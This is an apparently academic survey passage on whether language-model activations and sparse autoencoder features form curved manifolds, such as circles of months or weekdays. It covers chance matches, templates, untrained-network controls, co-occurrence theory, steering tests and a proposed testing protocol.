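The seven days of the week have 6!/2 = 360 distinct orders around a circle, ignoring starting point and direction. A plane in which the days fall in a random order therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of showing the correct week. Accepting one swapped pair of neighbours as well raises the chance to 1 in 45. The twelve months have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 orders, so a correct circle of months is practically impossible by chance.

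Checking more plots also raises the chance of finding a correctly ordered circle by accident. For each cluster of features in GPT-2, Engels and colleagues calculated their indices in up to four planes, formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. For the published plots, they chose the components that showed the circle most clearly. With four planes, the chance that randomly ordered days appear in the correct order in at least one plane rises to about 1 in 90 per cluster. If all 1,000 clusters had contained the seven days in random orders, the search would have found about 11 correct weekday circles. The same calculation for the twelve months gives only about 0.0002 correct circles. Few clusters can have contained all seven days, however, so there were far fewer chances to find a weekday circle by accident.

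Researchers may also recognise more than one meaningful order. Someone who finds seven clusters of points might accept calendar order, alphabetical order or order of frequency, and each adds another 1 in 360 to the probability of a match by chance. These alternatives are harder to count because researchers rarely write down which orders they would have accepted, which is a reason to specify the order before looking.

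Fitting a probe to a circle makes a match even more likely. Dyer and Kording give the example of jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in neural data that has found them where none exist. The circular probe of Engels and colleagues has the same weakness. With five components that all separate the seven days, it would explain on average 5/6 (83%) of the variance of its target, even if the days were placed around the circle in random order. For twelve months, it would explain 5/11 (45%).

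The control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any fitting. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, did this for word embeddings of the months. They predicted that the first four components would form two circles, one with a single turn per year and one with two. After they rotated each predicted circle to best fit the data, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

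This result rules out a random order, as do the circles of months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. But few people would expect one, since January has more in common with February than with July. Shuffling labels does not test the serious alternative, which is a set of discrete items that are more alike the closer they are in the calendar.

### Averages and templates

Researchers often average the activations for each value of a variable before applying PCA. This removes noise, but it can also create a curve that no individual activation lies near.

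Suppose a model has only three discrete states for a position in a line of text, "start", "middle" and "end", which put the activation at the points a, b and c. Let t be the position, from 0 to 1, and suppose the model is in the three states with probabilities (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t². The average activation at t is then

m(t) = (1 − t)²a + 2t(1 − t)b + t²c

The averages form a smooth, one-dimensional curve, and two principal components explain all of its variance. But every activation is at one of three points, a, b or c. If these are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the average halfway along the line is 0.61 away from the nearest activation.

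Average feature strengths have the same problem. A feature that is on in the "middle" state and off otherwise has an average strength of 2t(1 − t), a smooth hill. So the hill-shaped profiles of character-count features do not show that each feature's strength changes gradually from one activation to the next.

Single activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku determine the character count with a typical error of about 5, which rules out a model with only three discrete states but not one with somewhat more. Nine states, each covering about 17 of the 150 characters, would allow a root-mean-square error of 5. The direct test is to plot individual activations at a fixed character count and check whether they lie around their average or gather at a few separate points.

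Templates can mislead in a related way. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) obtained activations for the months in Gemma-2-2b from a fixed sentence, "The month of the year is", followed by the name of a month. Because only the month varies, PCA can find no other source of variation, as with the fixed sentences for Llama 3.1 8B. In ordinary text, the same circle might account for a tiny share of the variance.

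A template can also introduce patterns. Gemma-2-2b reads the digits of a number as separate tokens, and Karkada and colleagues found that years with the same last digit or digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar activations. For the American states, the largest component mainly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, so they left it out of their plots. They also excluded "May" when computing the components for word embeddings, because the word has other meanings. These exclusions are reasonable and openly stated, but they also bring the plots closer to the expected shape.

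One control is to find the plane using one template and then project activations from other templates, or from ordinary text, onto it. If the order disappears, the template produced it. The clusters of SAE features that Engels and colleagues found are less likely to have this problem because they did not depend on a template.

### Untrained networks

A shape that also appears in a network with random weights cannot be the product of training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to SAEs, though not to their geometry. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each model:

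- the trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a model randomised in the same way except for its token embeddings and output weights
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, as a control that should fail

They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each one. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text had activated the feature. In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. The control scored close to chance. The scores for random networks were lower in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer models.

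In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they responded to one or a few tokens in every layer. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high interpretability scores are not enough to show that SAEs learn something from training, not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

They suggest two explanations. Text may already be a mixture of many sparse concepts, and a random network may preserve this mixture. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by any matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions. Alternatively, random networks may make activations sparser than their inputs. In toy experiments, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs of a small random network from sparse codes more easily than the inputs, even when the inputs were Gaussian noise.

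The same reasoning gives some predictions about circles, which depend on how the experiment is set up:

- If the random network keeps the trained token embeddings, a circle of months in those embeddings should survive into later layers, because random matrices roughly preserve angles.
- If the embeddings are random too and the prompts use a fixed template, the circle should disappear. The months then have unrelated vectors and identical contexts, so all pairs of months are about equally similar.
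- If the embeddings are random but the activations are averages over ordinary text, the circle could return. Attention mixes earlier words into each activation, even with random weights. The average for "January" would then contain traces of winter words, and the average for "July" traces of summer ones.

An experiment with a fully random network could therefore give opposite results for templates and for averages. With templates, a circle in the trained model but not in the random one would show that training had put the months in order. With averages, a circle in both models would show that the words around the months were enough to produce it.

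Some measurements reliably distinguish trained networks from those with random weights. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how strongly each output feature of a network component responds to a small change in each input feature. Far fewer of these responses were substantial in trained models than in models with random weights. This held for ordinary SAEs and for SAEs designed to make the responses sparse. Measures of how features affect one another may therefore be better evidence of learned computation than measures of the features alone.

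Earlier checkpoints of a model can serve as a control. In Chaudhari's small line-break model, the curve for the character count appeared only partway through training, so the architecture and input alone did not produce it.

### Circles from word counts

Karkada and colleagues trace many of these shapes to how often words appear near each other. They start with word embeddings, for which the mathematics is tractable. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur within a short distance of each other. An earlier result says that algorithms such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate

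M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

M is positive for pairs of words that occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative for pairs that do so less often. If M depends only on the interval between two months, the wave argument applies directly, and the months must form circles.

In Wikipedia, M falls roughly exponentially with the interval. Let σ be the interval over which it falls by a factor of e, as a fraction of half a year. Karkada and colleagues show that, for a long cycle of evenly spaced words, the variance along the n-th wave is then proportional to

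1 / (1 + π²n²σ²)

The slowest wave dominates and produces the circle, and the faster waves produce the ripples. For twelve months, the discrete version of this formula leaves at least 37% of the centred variance outside the circle, however large σ is. The theory therefore predicts a bent loop that looks like a circle only from one direction. For concepts with two ends, such as historical years, it predicts a rippled open curve.

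Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on about 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found both shapes, which matched the predicted curves well. The activations of Gemma-2-2b had similar shapes. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the events of those years together. The kinks suggest that the curve represents how people write about time rather than time itself.

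Karkada and colleagues also prove that a linear map can recover the year, or the latitude and longitude of a place, from the first few waves, and that the error shrinks as more waves are added. Word counts alone would therefore lead one to expect linear probes for such quantities to succeed.

The months can form a circle in word embeddings because of the other words that occur near them. To remove the effect of lists such as "January, February, March", Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still had the months in a circle and in the right order. Other words supplied the information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were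 not.

Their explanation is that many words depend on a hidden variable, the time of year. If word i is most common at time tᵢ, its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g has a peak at zero and averages to zero over the year. Two words then co-occur at a rate that depends only on the interval between their peaks, so all seasonal words together form a circle. Because thousands of words contribute, deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes it.

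Storan and colleagues extend the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur together depends largely on their musical relationship and not on the key. From this, the theory predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords. The predicted positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with embeddings learned from the chorales.

Storan and colleagues also reexamined a report that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. In five of the seven models, the activations also contained faster waves over the sphere, the counterpart of the ripples on a circle. They conclude that the representation is not a sphere. The ripples make it span more dimensions than a plain sphere would, but its intrinsic dimension is still 2. They found the same kind of structure, less clearly, in word embeddings trained on only four astronomy books.

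The theory does not fully explain language models. Its proofs cover only word embeddings, and Karkada and colleagues say the theory usually gets the overall size of the waves wrong, though not their relative sizes. A language model can also go beyond counts by using context. When a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the circle in Gemma-2-2b became more regular from layer to layer. Fixed word embeddings cannot do this, because they give "May" the same vector in every sentence.

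### Whether inherited structure is trivial

One response to these results is that circles of months are trivial. A table of word counts contains the same circle, even though it computes nothing. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it cannot do calendar arithmetic. According to this response, finding a circle in a network adds little to the accepted fact that the network learned which words occur together.

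The opposite response is that manifolds are supposed to reflect the structure of the data, and the circle of months does this by reflecting the seasons. On this view, a structure can be real even when we can explain where it comes from. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* takes this side, citing the symmetries in text as a reason to expect manifolds for any concept with continuous values. It also uses steering to argue that these manifolds are more than geometric artefacts.

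Both responses are partly right because they concern different claims. A circle inherited from word counts is evidence that the network represents the structure of its data, but not that it uses the circle to calculate. Only interventions can provide evidence of that use, and those on Mistral 7B do so for the days of the week.

It is unclear whether "manifold" adds anything to "similar items have similar vectors". For seven days or twelve months, a table of similarities contains everything that PCA can show, and the circle only displays them. The experiment with seasonal words is better evidence for a continuum. If words such as "ski" have their own positions in the yearly cycle, the months are twelve points on a circle that many other words help to fill. But "ski" also has many properties unrelated to the season, so its full vector may be far from the circle even if its projection lies on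 it.

Inheritance also explains little about SAEs, because word counts can explain why the activations for the months form a loop but not how an SAE divides that loop among its features.

The curve for character counts is harder to dismiss as trivial. The model has to compute the information that puts the counts in order, because the number of characters since the last line break is not a word and does not appear in a table of co-occurrences.

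## Tests that can tell a manifold from its rivals

Even when a model has to compute an ordered quantity such as the character count, its activations need not lie on a curve. At least four descriptions could fit a group of related features:

- In a flat subspace, the values lie along a straight line or fill a plane, so the point halfway between two possible activations is also a possible activation.
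- With separate clusters, each value has its own tight cluster and nothing lies between them. Similar values may still have neighbouring clusters.
- In a simplex or hierarchy, the values are categories. Equally different categories are the corners of a simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle to any number of corners. If the categories divide into subcategories, the distances between them follow a branching tree.
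- On a curved manifold, neighbouring values run into one another, and a straight line between distant values leaves the manifold.

A plot often can't distinguish these descriptions, since seven clusters in a ring look much like seven points on a circle. But the descriptions make different predictions about distances, holes, the effects of steering, and values left out of the fit.

### Held-out values

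A curve through known values should predict the others. One can test this by leaving out a value, fitting the curve to the rest, and measuring how far the missing value lies from its predicted position. For evenly spaced values, the simplest prediction is the midpoint between the two neighbours. The table gives the error of this prediction as a share of the distance between neighbours.

| Arrangement | Relative error |
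|---|---|
| Points on a straight line | 0 |
| 24 hours on a circle | 0.13 |
| 7 days on a circle | 0.43 |
| Random walk in many dimensions | 0.71 |
| 7 days with dot products of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Corners of a simplex | 0.87 |

In a PCA plot, the random walk looks like a smooth curve and the days in the fifth row look like a perfect heptagon, but in the full space both are closer to a simplex than to a circle. A smoother curve would reduce the error for the hours, but for a simplex, no curve within the span of the other corners could bring the error below 0.71. If the values fill a plane in no particular order, the missing value lies in that plane, but there is no reason to expect it near a curve through the others.

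Any PCA must also leave out the missing value, or the prediction will depend on it. Noise is another problem because it pushes the error towards 0.87 for every arrangement. Comparing averages from two halves of the data gives an estimate of the noise.

A low error doesn't distinguish a manifold from separate clusters, since 24 clusters evenly spaced around a circle would give the same 0.13. Ruling out clusters requires testing inputs with values between the named ones, such as the "very late on Monday" prompts of Engels and colleagues, and examining single activations as well as averages.

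### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues derived a test for concepts with a known distance between values, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the corresponding unit vectors v and v′ depends only on the distance d between the values:

cos(v, v′) = g(d²), where g decreases at zero

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos(v, v′). For a short step, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Adding up ever shorter steps gives their theorem:

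length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path between the values

The formula depends only on g near zero, so it holds even if similarity behaves oddly over long distances. For example, on the rippled five-dimensional loop described earlier, the length of an arc is always 1.41 times its angle in radians.

Modell and colleagues estimated lengths by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours, using the smallest k that kept all the points connected, and finding the shortest route along the links. They applied this to colour names and dates of the year using embeddings from an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into one vector. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used GPT-2-small activations rebuilt from the SAE features that Engels and colleagues had found.

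The years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the lengths did not match the number of years between points, because recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019, and found a correlation of 0.99 between the lengths and the distances on this new scale. On it, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. For dates, the correlation was 0.97 with no change of scale. The evidence for colours was weaker.

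The 0.99 result for years is less impressive than it looks, because the logarithmic scale was chosen after the ordinary one had failed, and some scale will always fit points along a curve exactly. A more convincing test would take a model released in another year, put that year into the formula, and predict the spacing before measuring it.

The random walk would pass this test too. The positions nearest to any point on the walk are those just before and after it, so the shortest route along the links follows the walk, and its length is nearly proportional to the number of steps. Discrete items that become less similar with distance could also pass. A high correlation therefore rules out a simplex or a random order, but not separate clusters in the right order.

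The procedure also leaves some choices to the researcher. Modell and colleagues had to project the text embeddings onto a few principal components before the distances matched, although the remaining components often had clear structure. They warn that a single false link can create a shortcut between distant parts of a curve, and that researchers often have to remove such links by hand.

### The tree of life in a DNA model

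Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) applied the distance test to a much more complicated concept, the evolutionary relationships between species of bacteria. Evo 2 is the Arc Institute's open model of DNA. The known distances came from an evolutionary tree of more than 2,400 species, in which the distance between two species is the total length of the branches connecting them. Those lengths reflect mutations in 120 genes.

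Similar DNA sequences would give similar activations even if the model represented nothing about evolution. Goodfire therefore sampled random 4,000-letter stretches covering about 5% of each genome, and averaged the activations from the second half of every stretch into one point per species. The lengths of the shortest routes between these points correlated with evolutionary distance, except at the largest distances, which almost always involved one unusual order of bacteria.

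Goodfire then tested a flat alternative by training a linear map to a 10-dimensional subspace in which cosine similarity would match evolutionary distance. The correlation was 0.98, and the subspace contained about 70% of the variance. For species from whole branches of the tree that were left out of training, the correlation was about 0.9. So most of the evolutionary information is available without measuring distance along a curve. Goodfire interprets the manifold as a flat structure with ripples on top, and leaves open whether the ripples carry biological meaning or only keep similar species apart.

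Simple statistics of the genome may explain much of this structure. Counts of combinations of up to four DNA letters were enough to predict positions in the subspace with a correlation of about 0.9. Related species have similar counts, just as neighbouring months appear with similar seasonal words. The model may therefore represent these counts without representing ancestry itself.

Matching distances also can't decide between a surface and a hierarchy, because an evolutionary tree is itself a hierarchy. A tree is not a manifold at its branching points. One way to separate them is the four-point condition, a standard test for whether distances fit a tree. For any four points a, b, c and d on a tree, the two largest of these sums are equal:

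D(a,b) + D(c,d), D(a,c) + D(b,d), D(a,d) + D(b,c)

For four evenly spaced points on a circle, with a quarter turn as the unit of length, the sums are 2, 4 and 2, so the circle fails. Points on a line and the corners of a simplex pass because they are special cases of trees.

### Loops and cavities

Persistent homology looks for holes in a set of points without fitting a curve or using labels. It works as follows:

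1. Choose a distance r and link every pair of points no further apart than r.
2. Fill in every triangle whose corners are all linked, and every tetrahedron whose corners are all linked.
3. Count the separate pieces, the loops that the triangles have not filled, and the hollow cavities.
4. Increase r from zero, and record when each piece, loop or cavity appears and disappears.

Noise mostly creates short-lived loops. By contrast, 24 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 produce a loop that appears at r = 0.26 and lasts until r = 1.73. A torus has two lasting loops and one cavity, and a sphere has a cavity but no loop. Separate clusters remain separate pieces over a wide range of r.

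A straight line, a filled disc, a tree, a simplex and an open curve all form one piece without holes, so the method can't distinguish the twisting curve for character counts from a straight line. A loop doesn't establish continuity either. The seven days with dot products of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are only seven points, but they have a loop from r = 0.89 to r = 1.34.

Neuroscientists have already used this method with a good control. Grid cells are neurons that each fire when an animal is at regularly spaced places. Some groups of grid cells have the same spacing but different offsets, so their joint activity should repeat when the animal moves far enough in either of two directions. This would make the set of activity patterns a torus. Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded many grid cells in rats simultaneously and found the two loops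 and the cavity of a torus. For comparison, they shifted each cell's activity in time by a random amount, which preserved its firing pattern but broke its timing relative to the other cells. The loops and the cavity lasted longer in the real data than in the shifted data. The torus also appeared during sleep, when the rat's movements could not have produced it.

For an SAE, one could apply the same method to the strengths of a group of features, then shuffle each feature's strengths independently across activations and apply it again. Shuffling preserves how often and how strongly each feature is active. A loop that lasts much longer in the real data than in the shuffled data would rule out independent features, but not a ring of discrete items. One group usually has too few decoder directions to run this test on them instead, since ten directions could outline a loop but probably not a torus.

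### Steering along the curve or straight across

If a concept's values lie on a curve, a straight line between two distant values passes through activations that the model rarely or never produces. For weekdays on a circle of radius 1, the line from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 of the centre. Researchers can therefore move an activation along the line and along the curve, and compare the model's outputs.

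In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer, reduced these averages to 64 principal components, and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, through them. They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of probabilities for the possible answers.

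The table compares the two kinds of path. The correlations, measured before any steering, relate distances in activation space to distances along the output curve. The deviations measure how far the outputs strayed from the output curve during steering.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
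| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

When Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model along the curve, its most likely answer moved through the intermediate values in order. When they steered along the straight path, the most likely answer jumped between values that were not neighbours. Near the middle of that path, the model sometimes gave unrelated tokens more probability than any single answer.

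This is good evidence against a flat subspace, in which the two paths would coincide. *PersonaManifold* (2026) likewise notes that the two methods of steering between personas are equivalent where the manifold is locally flat.

The steering result is much weaker evidence against separate clusters or a simplex. The fitted curve passes through the average activation for every value, so steering along it from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. The model would then name the days in order even if the averages were seven unrelated points. The straight path uses only the averages for Monday and Thursday. If those were two corners of a simplex, steering along this path would also switch the model's answer from Monday to Thursday without passing through the days between.

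One useful control would be to steer along straight segments through the same averages. If this worked as well as the smooth curve, the result would depend only on which averages the path passes through. A second control would be to fit the curve without Wednesday and steer from Tuesday to Thursday. If the days lie on a well-sampled curve, Wednesday should become the most likely answer partway along, whereas if they form a simplex, the model should move from Tuesday to Thursday without favouring Wednesday.

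Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs, without using the activation curve as a target. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 compared with 0.24 for ages. But activations that make the model answer "Wednesday" would tend to lie near the Wednesday average under any of the four descriptions. Layer 28 is also close to the end of the model's 32 layers, where a close match between activations and outputs is less surprising than in an early layer.

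Another experiment, by Wurgaft and colleagues, addresses the objection that such shapes merely reflect word counts. They assigned arbitrary tokens to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk on it, so the model could learn which tokens were neighbours only from the prompt. Distances along a fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the corresponding output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Steering along one coordinate of the surface changed the row but barely affected the column, and steering along the other did the reverse. The model had therefore built a two-dimensional arrangement from context, though one with only 25 discrete positions.

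They report similar results for a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering along the straight path blurred it. The match between activation distances and output distances is weaker evidence here, because they computed the "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) allows a sharper comparison, because its outputs should follow a normal distribution whose mean can vary. The experiment steered from a mean of 300 towards 700, with a standard deviation of 100 at both ends. The standard deviation stayed close to 100 along the curve but was too large on the straight path when the mean was 500. An equal mixture of the two end distributions would have a standard deviation of 224, so the excess suggests that the straight path partly mixes the endpoints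 instead of representing an intermediate value.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, measured curvature before comparing steering methods. They divided the shortest distance between two points along the data by the straight-line distance, which gives 1 on a line and 1.57 for opposite points on a circle. A nonlinear steering method beat a linear one based on PCA, especially where this ratio was high. But the ratio can also be high when the data don't follow a smooth curve. It is about 10 for the two ends of a 100-step random walk, and noise raises it in a flat cloud because the shortest route zigzags between points. The ratio should therefore be compared with the ratio from a null model that has the same noise.

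A researcher who supplies labelled averages and decides whether they form a line or a loop has assumed part of the answer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labelled averages and a prescribed shape by learning a measure of distance on activation space and steering along its shortest paths. The method reliably reached the target answer on four arithmetic tasks. On tasks with fewer possible answers, its intermediate outputs were more natural than those of other methods.

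All these experiments moved activations directly rather than through SAE features. Testing whether a group of SAE features covers a manifold would require rebuilding the curve from those features alone and steering along the rebuilt curve. The straight path may also produce poor outputs because the model handles any unfamiliar activation badly, whether or not its later layers use the curve.

### Comparing models built for manifolds

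If manifolds are a better description than separate directions, a model built from manifolds should fit the activations better than an SAE of the same complexity. Complexity can be measured by the number of parameters or by the description length, the number of bits needed to write down the model and the codes at a given level of error.

For the circle of hours, an SAE with 24 features, only one of them active at a time, has a maximum error of 0.13 and needs 4.6 bits to identify the active feature. A model that stores the circle itself and rounds the angle to 24 positions has the same error and needs the same number of bits, but it takes fewer numbers to store. In 2,304 dimensions, the two directions that span the circle's plane take about 4,600 numbers, while 24 feature directions take about 55,000. An SAE that captures the circle with four features needs only about 9,200, so the advantage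 could be small. If the hours were 24 separate clusters, 24 features would be enough at any permitted error, but a continuous circle needs more features as the permitted error shrinks.

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replaced the linear response of an SAE feature with a quadratic one. The strength of a unit is a weighted sum of products of pairs of numbers in the activation. For example, the combination

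(u · x)² + (v · x)²

has the same value all the way around a circle in the plane of u and v, so one unit can represent the whole circle. The weights alone determine the plane, without any need to examine which features are active together.

Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They combined units that interacted strongly, projected activations onto the three most important dimensions of each combination, and inspected about 50 of the resulting plots. Most concepts appeared linear, but roughly half of the plots also had nonlinear structure, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years.

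That share is hard to interpret without a null model. Dooms and Gauderis plotted only the quarter of inputs that activated each combination most strongly, and selecting points by a quadratic quantity can create a hole in the plot. For example, the quarter of a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud furthest from its centre forms a ring around an empty disc of radius 1.67 standard deviations. Running the same procedure on Gaussian activations with the same covariance would show how much structure the selection adds.

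A bilinear autoencoder's reconstruction error is also hard to compare with an SAE's, because the bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the table of products xxᵀ, while the SAE reconstructs x. The products are the same for x and −x, so if the time of day is represented as a circle around the origin, midnight and noon have the same products. Dooms and Gauderis report that their method reconstructs the products better than SAEs do, but only their method was trained to do so.

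*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, compared three versions of its autoencoder on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. Each unit used one direction in the first version, a few directions in the second, and any number in the third. The error fell from each version to the next. This is weak evidence for manifolds, because each version can represent everything the previous one can. A comparison at equal description length would be more informative.

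In the second version, five dimensions captured most units well. Much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. The units Dooms and colleagues examined included cones, smooth transitions between meanings, and sets of separate clusters, such as those for the different tokens in "U.S.". A quadratic unit can therefore contain any of the rival structures, so its shape still needs testing. Autoencoders trained with different sparsity settings agreed on only 15–50% of individual units, but on over 90% of the overall subspace when the settings were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave interventions on the units to future work.

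*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces VAEase, a variational autoencoder with a nonlinear encoder and decoder. It adds random noise to every number in its code, and the encoder sets the amount of noise, σ, for each one. Numbers needed to reconstruct the input have σ near 0, and unneeded ones have σ = 1. VAEase multiplies each number by 1 − σ before decoding, so the unneeded ones become zero and a different set can be active for each input. The count of active numbers estimates the local dimension.

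Lu and colleagues prove that the best possible solution recovers certain structures when each data point lies on one of several low-dimensional manifolds. On data that included language-model activations, they also report sparser codes than SAEs of equal capacity, without a loss of accuracy. Matching capacity makes this a fairer comparison than most. But the theorem has two important limits. It requires a smooth one-to-one map from each manifold onto a flat space of the same dimension, which excludes circles. It also assigns each point to one manifold, whereas a language model's activation is probably a sum of points from many. One could treat each combination of manifolds as a separate manifold, but the number of combinations would be enormous. And since their decoder is nonlinear, a better fit would provide little evidence about where an SAE's decoder directions lie.

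### A protocol for the four claims

Before looking at the results, a researcher should fix the groups to test, the expected order and distances, and the thresholds that would count as failure. The researcher should also leave out features that never activate and measure several SAEs trained from different random starting points. The table lists one test for each claim.

| Claim | Measurement | Null model | Result against the claim |
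|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud: all decoder directions lie near one low-dimensional manifold | Calibrated intrinsic dimension at several distances, before and after merging near-duplicates | Gaussian directions with the same covariance, and an identical SAE trained on Gaussian activations | The estimate is no lower than in the null models, or is lower only before merging |
| Proximity: decoder directions lie close to the activations | Each direction's highest cosine similarity with any activation in new text, after subtracting the SAE's offset | Random directions with the same covariance as the activations | Most features have no match above a fixed limit, such as 0.9, or match no better than random directions |
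| Group: certain features jointly cover a manifold | Errors for held-out values, and the effect of steering through the gaps they leave, using the group's features alone | Shuffled labels, and a random walk with the same step length and noise | The errors match a null model, or steering never produces the missing value |
| Code: strengths have fewer degrees of freedom than sparsity allows | Local dimension of a group's strengths, among activations with the same features active | Each feature's strengths shuffled among those activations | The local dimension equals the number of active features |

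The code test can miss a manifold when the concept varies in strength, because strength adds a degree of freedom. In that case, it is better to look at which features are active together. For the circle of hours, for example, we expect neighbouring pairs to form a closed loop.

A test of the group claim for the same circle could go as follows:

1. Using half of the text, find a group of features that tend to be active for times of day.
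2. In the other half, rebuild the activations from this group alone and average them for each hour.
3. Leave out 3 a.m. and predict its average from those for 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. The error should be about 0.13 of the distance between neighbouring hours for a circle, and at least 0.71 for a random walk.
4. Plot single activations for times such as 3.30 a.m. They should lie between the hours and not gather at 3 a.m. or 4 a.m.
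5. Steer from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. along the curve fitted without 3 a.m., and check whether 3 a.m. becomes the most likely answer on the way.
6. Steer from midnight to noon along the curve and straight across. The curve should produce the hours between, while the straight path passes through the centre, where the hour has no definite value.

Steps 3 to 5 test whether the hours form a continuous sequence, and step 6 tests whether the sequence is curved. If step 3 or step 5 fails while the noise is low, the group does not cover a continuous manifold of hours. If only step 6 fails, a flat subspace is the simpler description.
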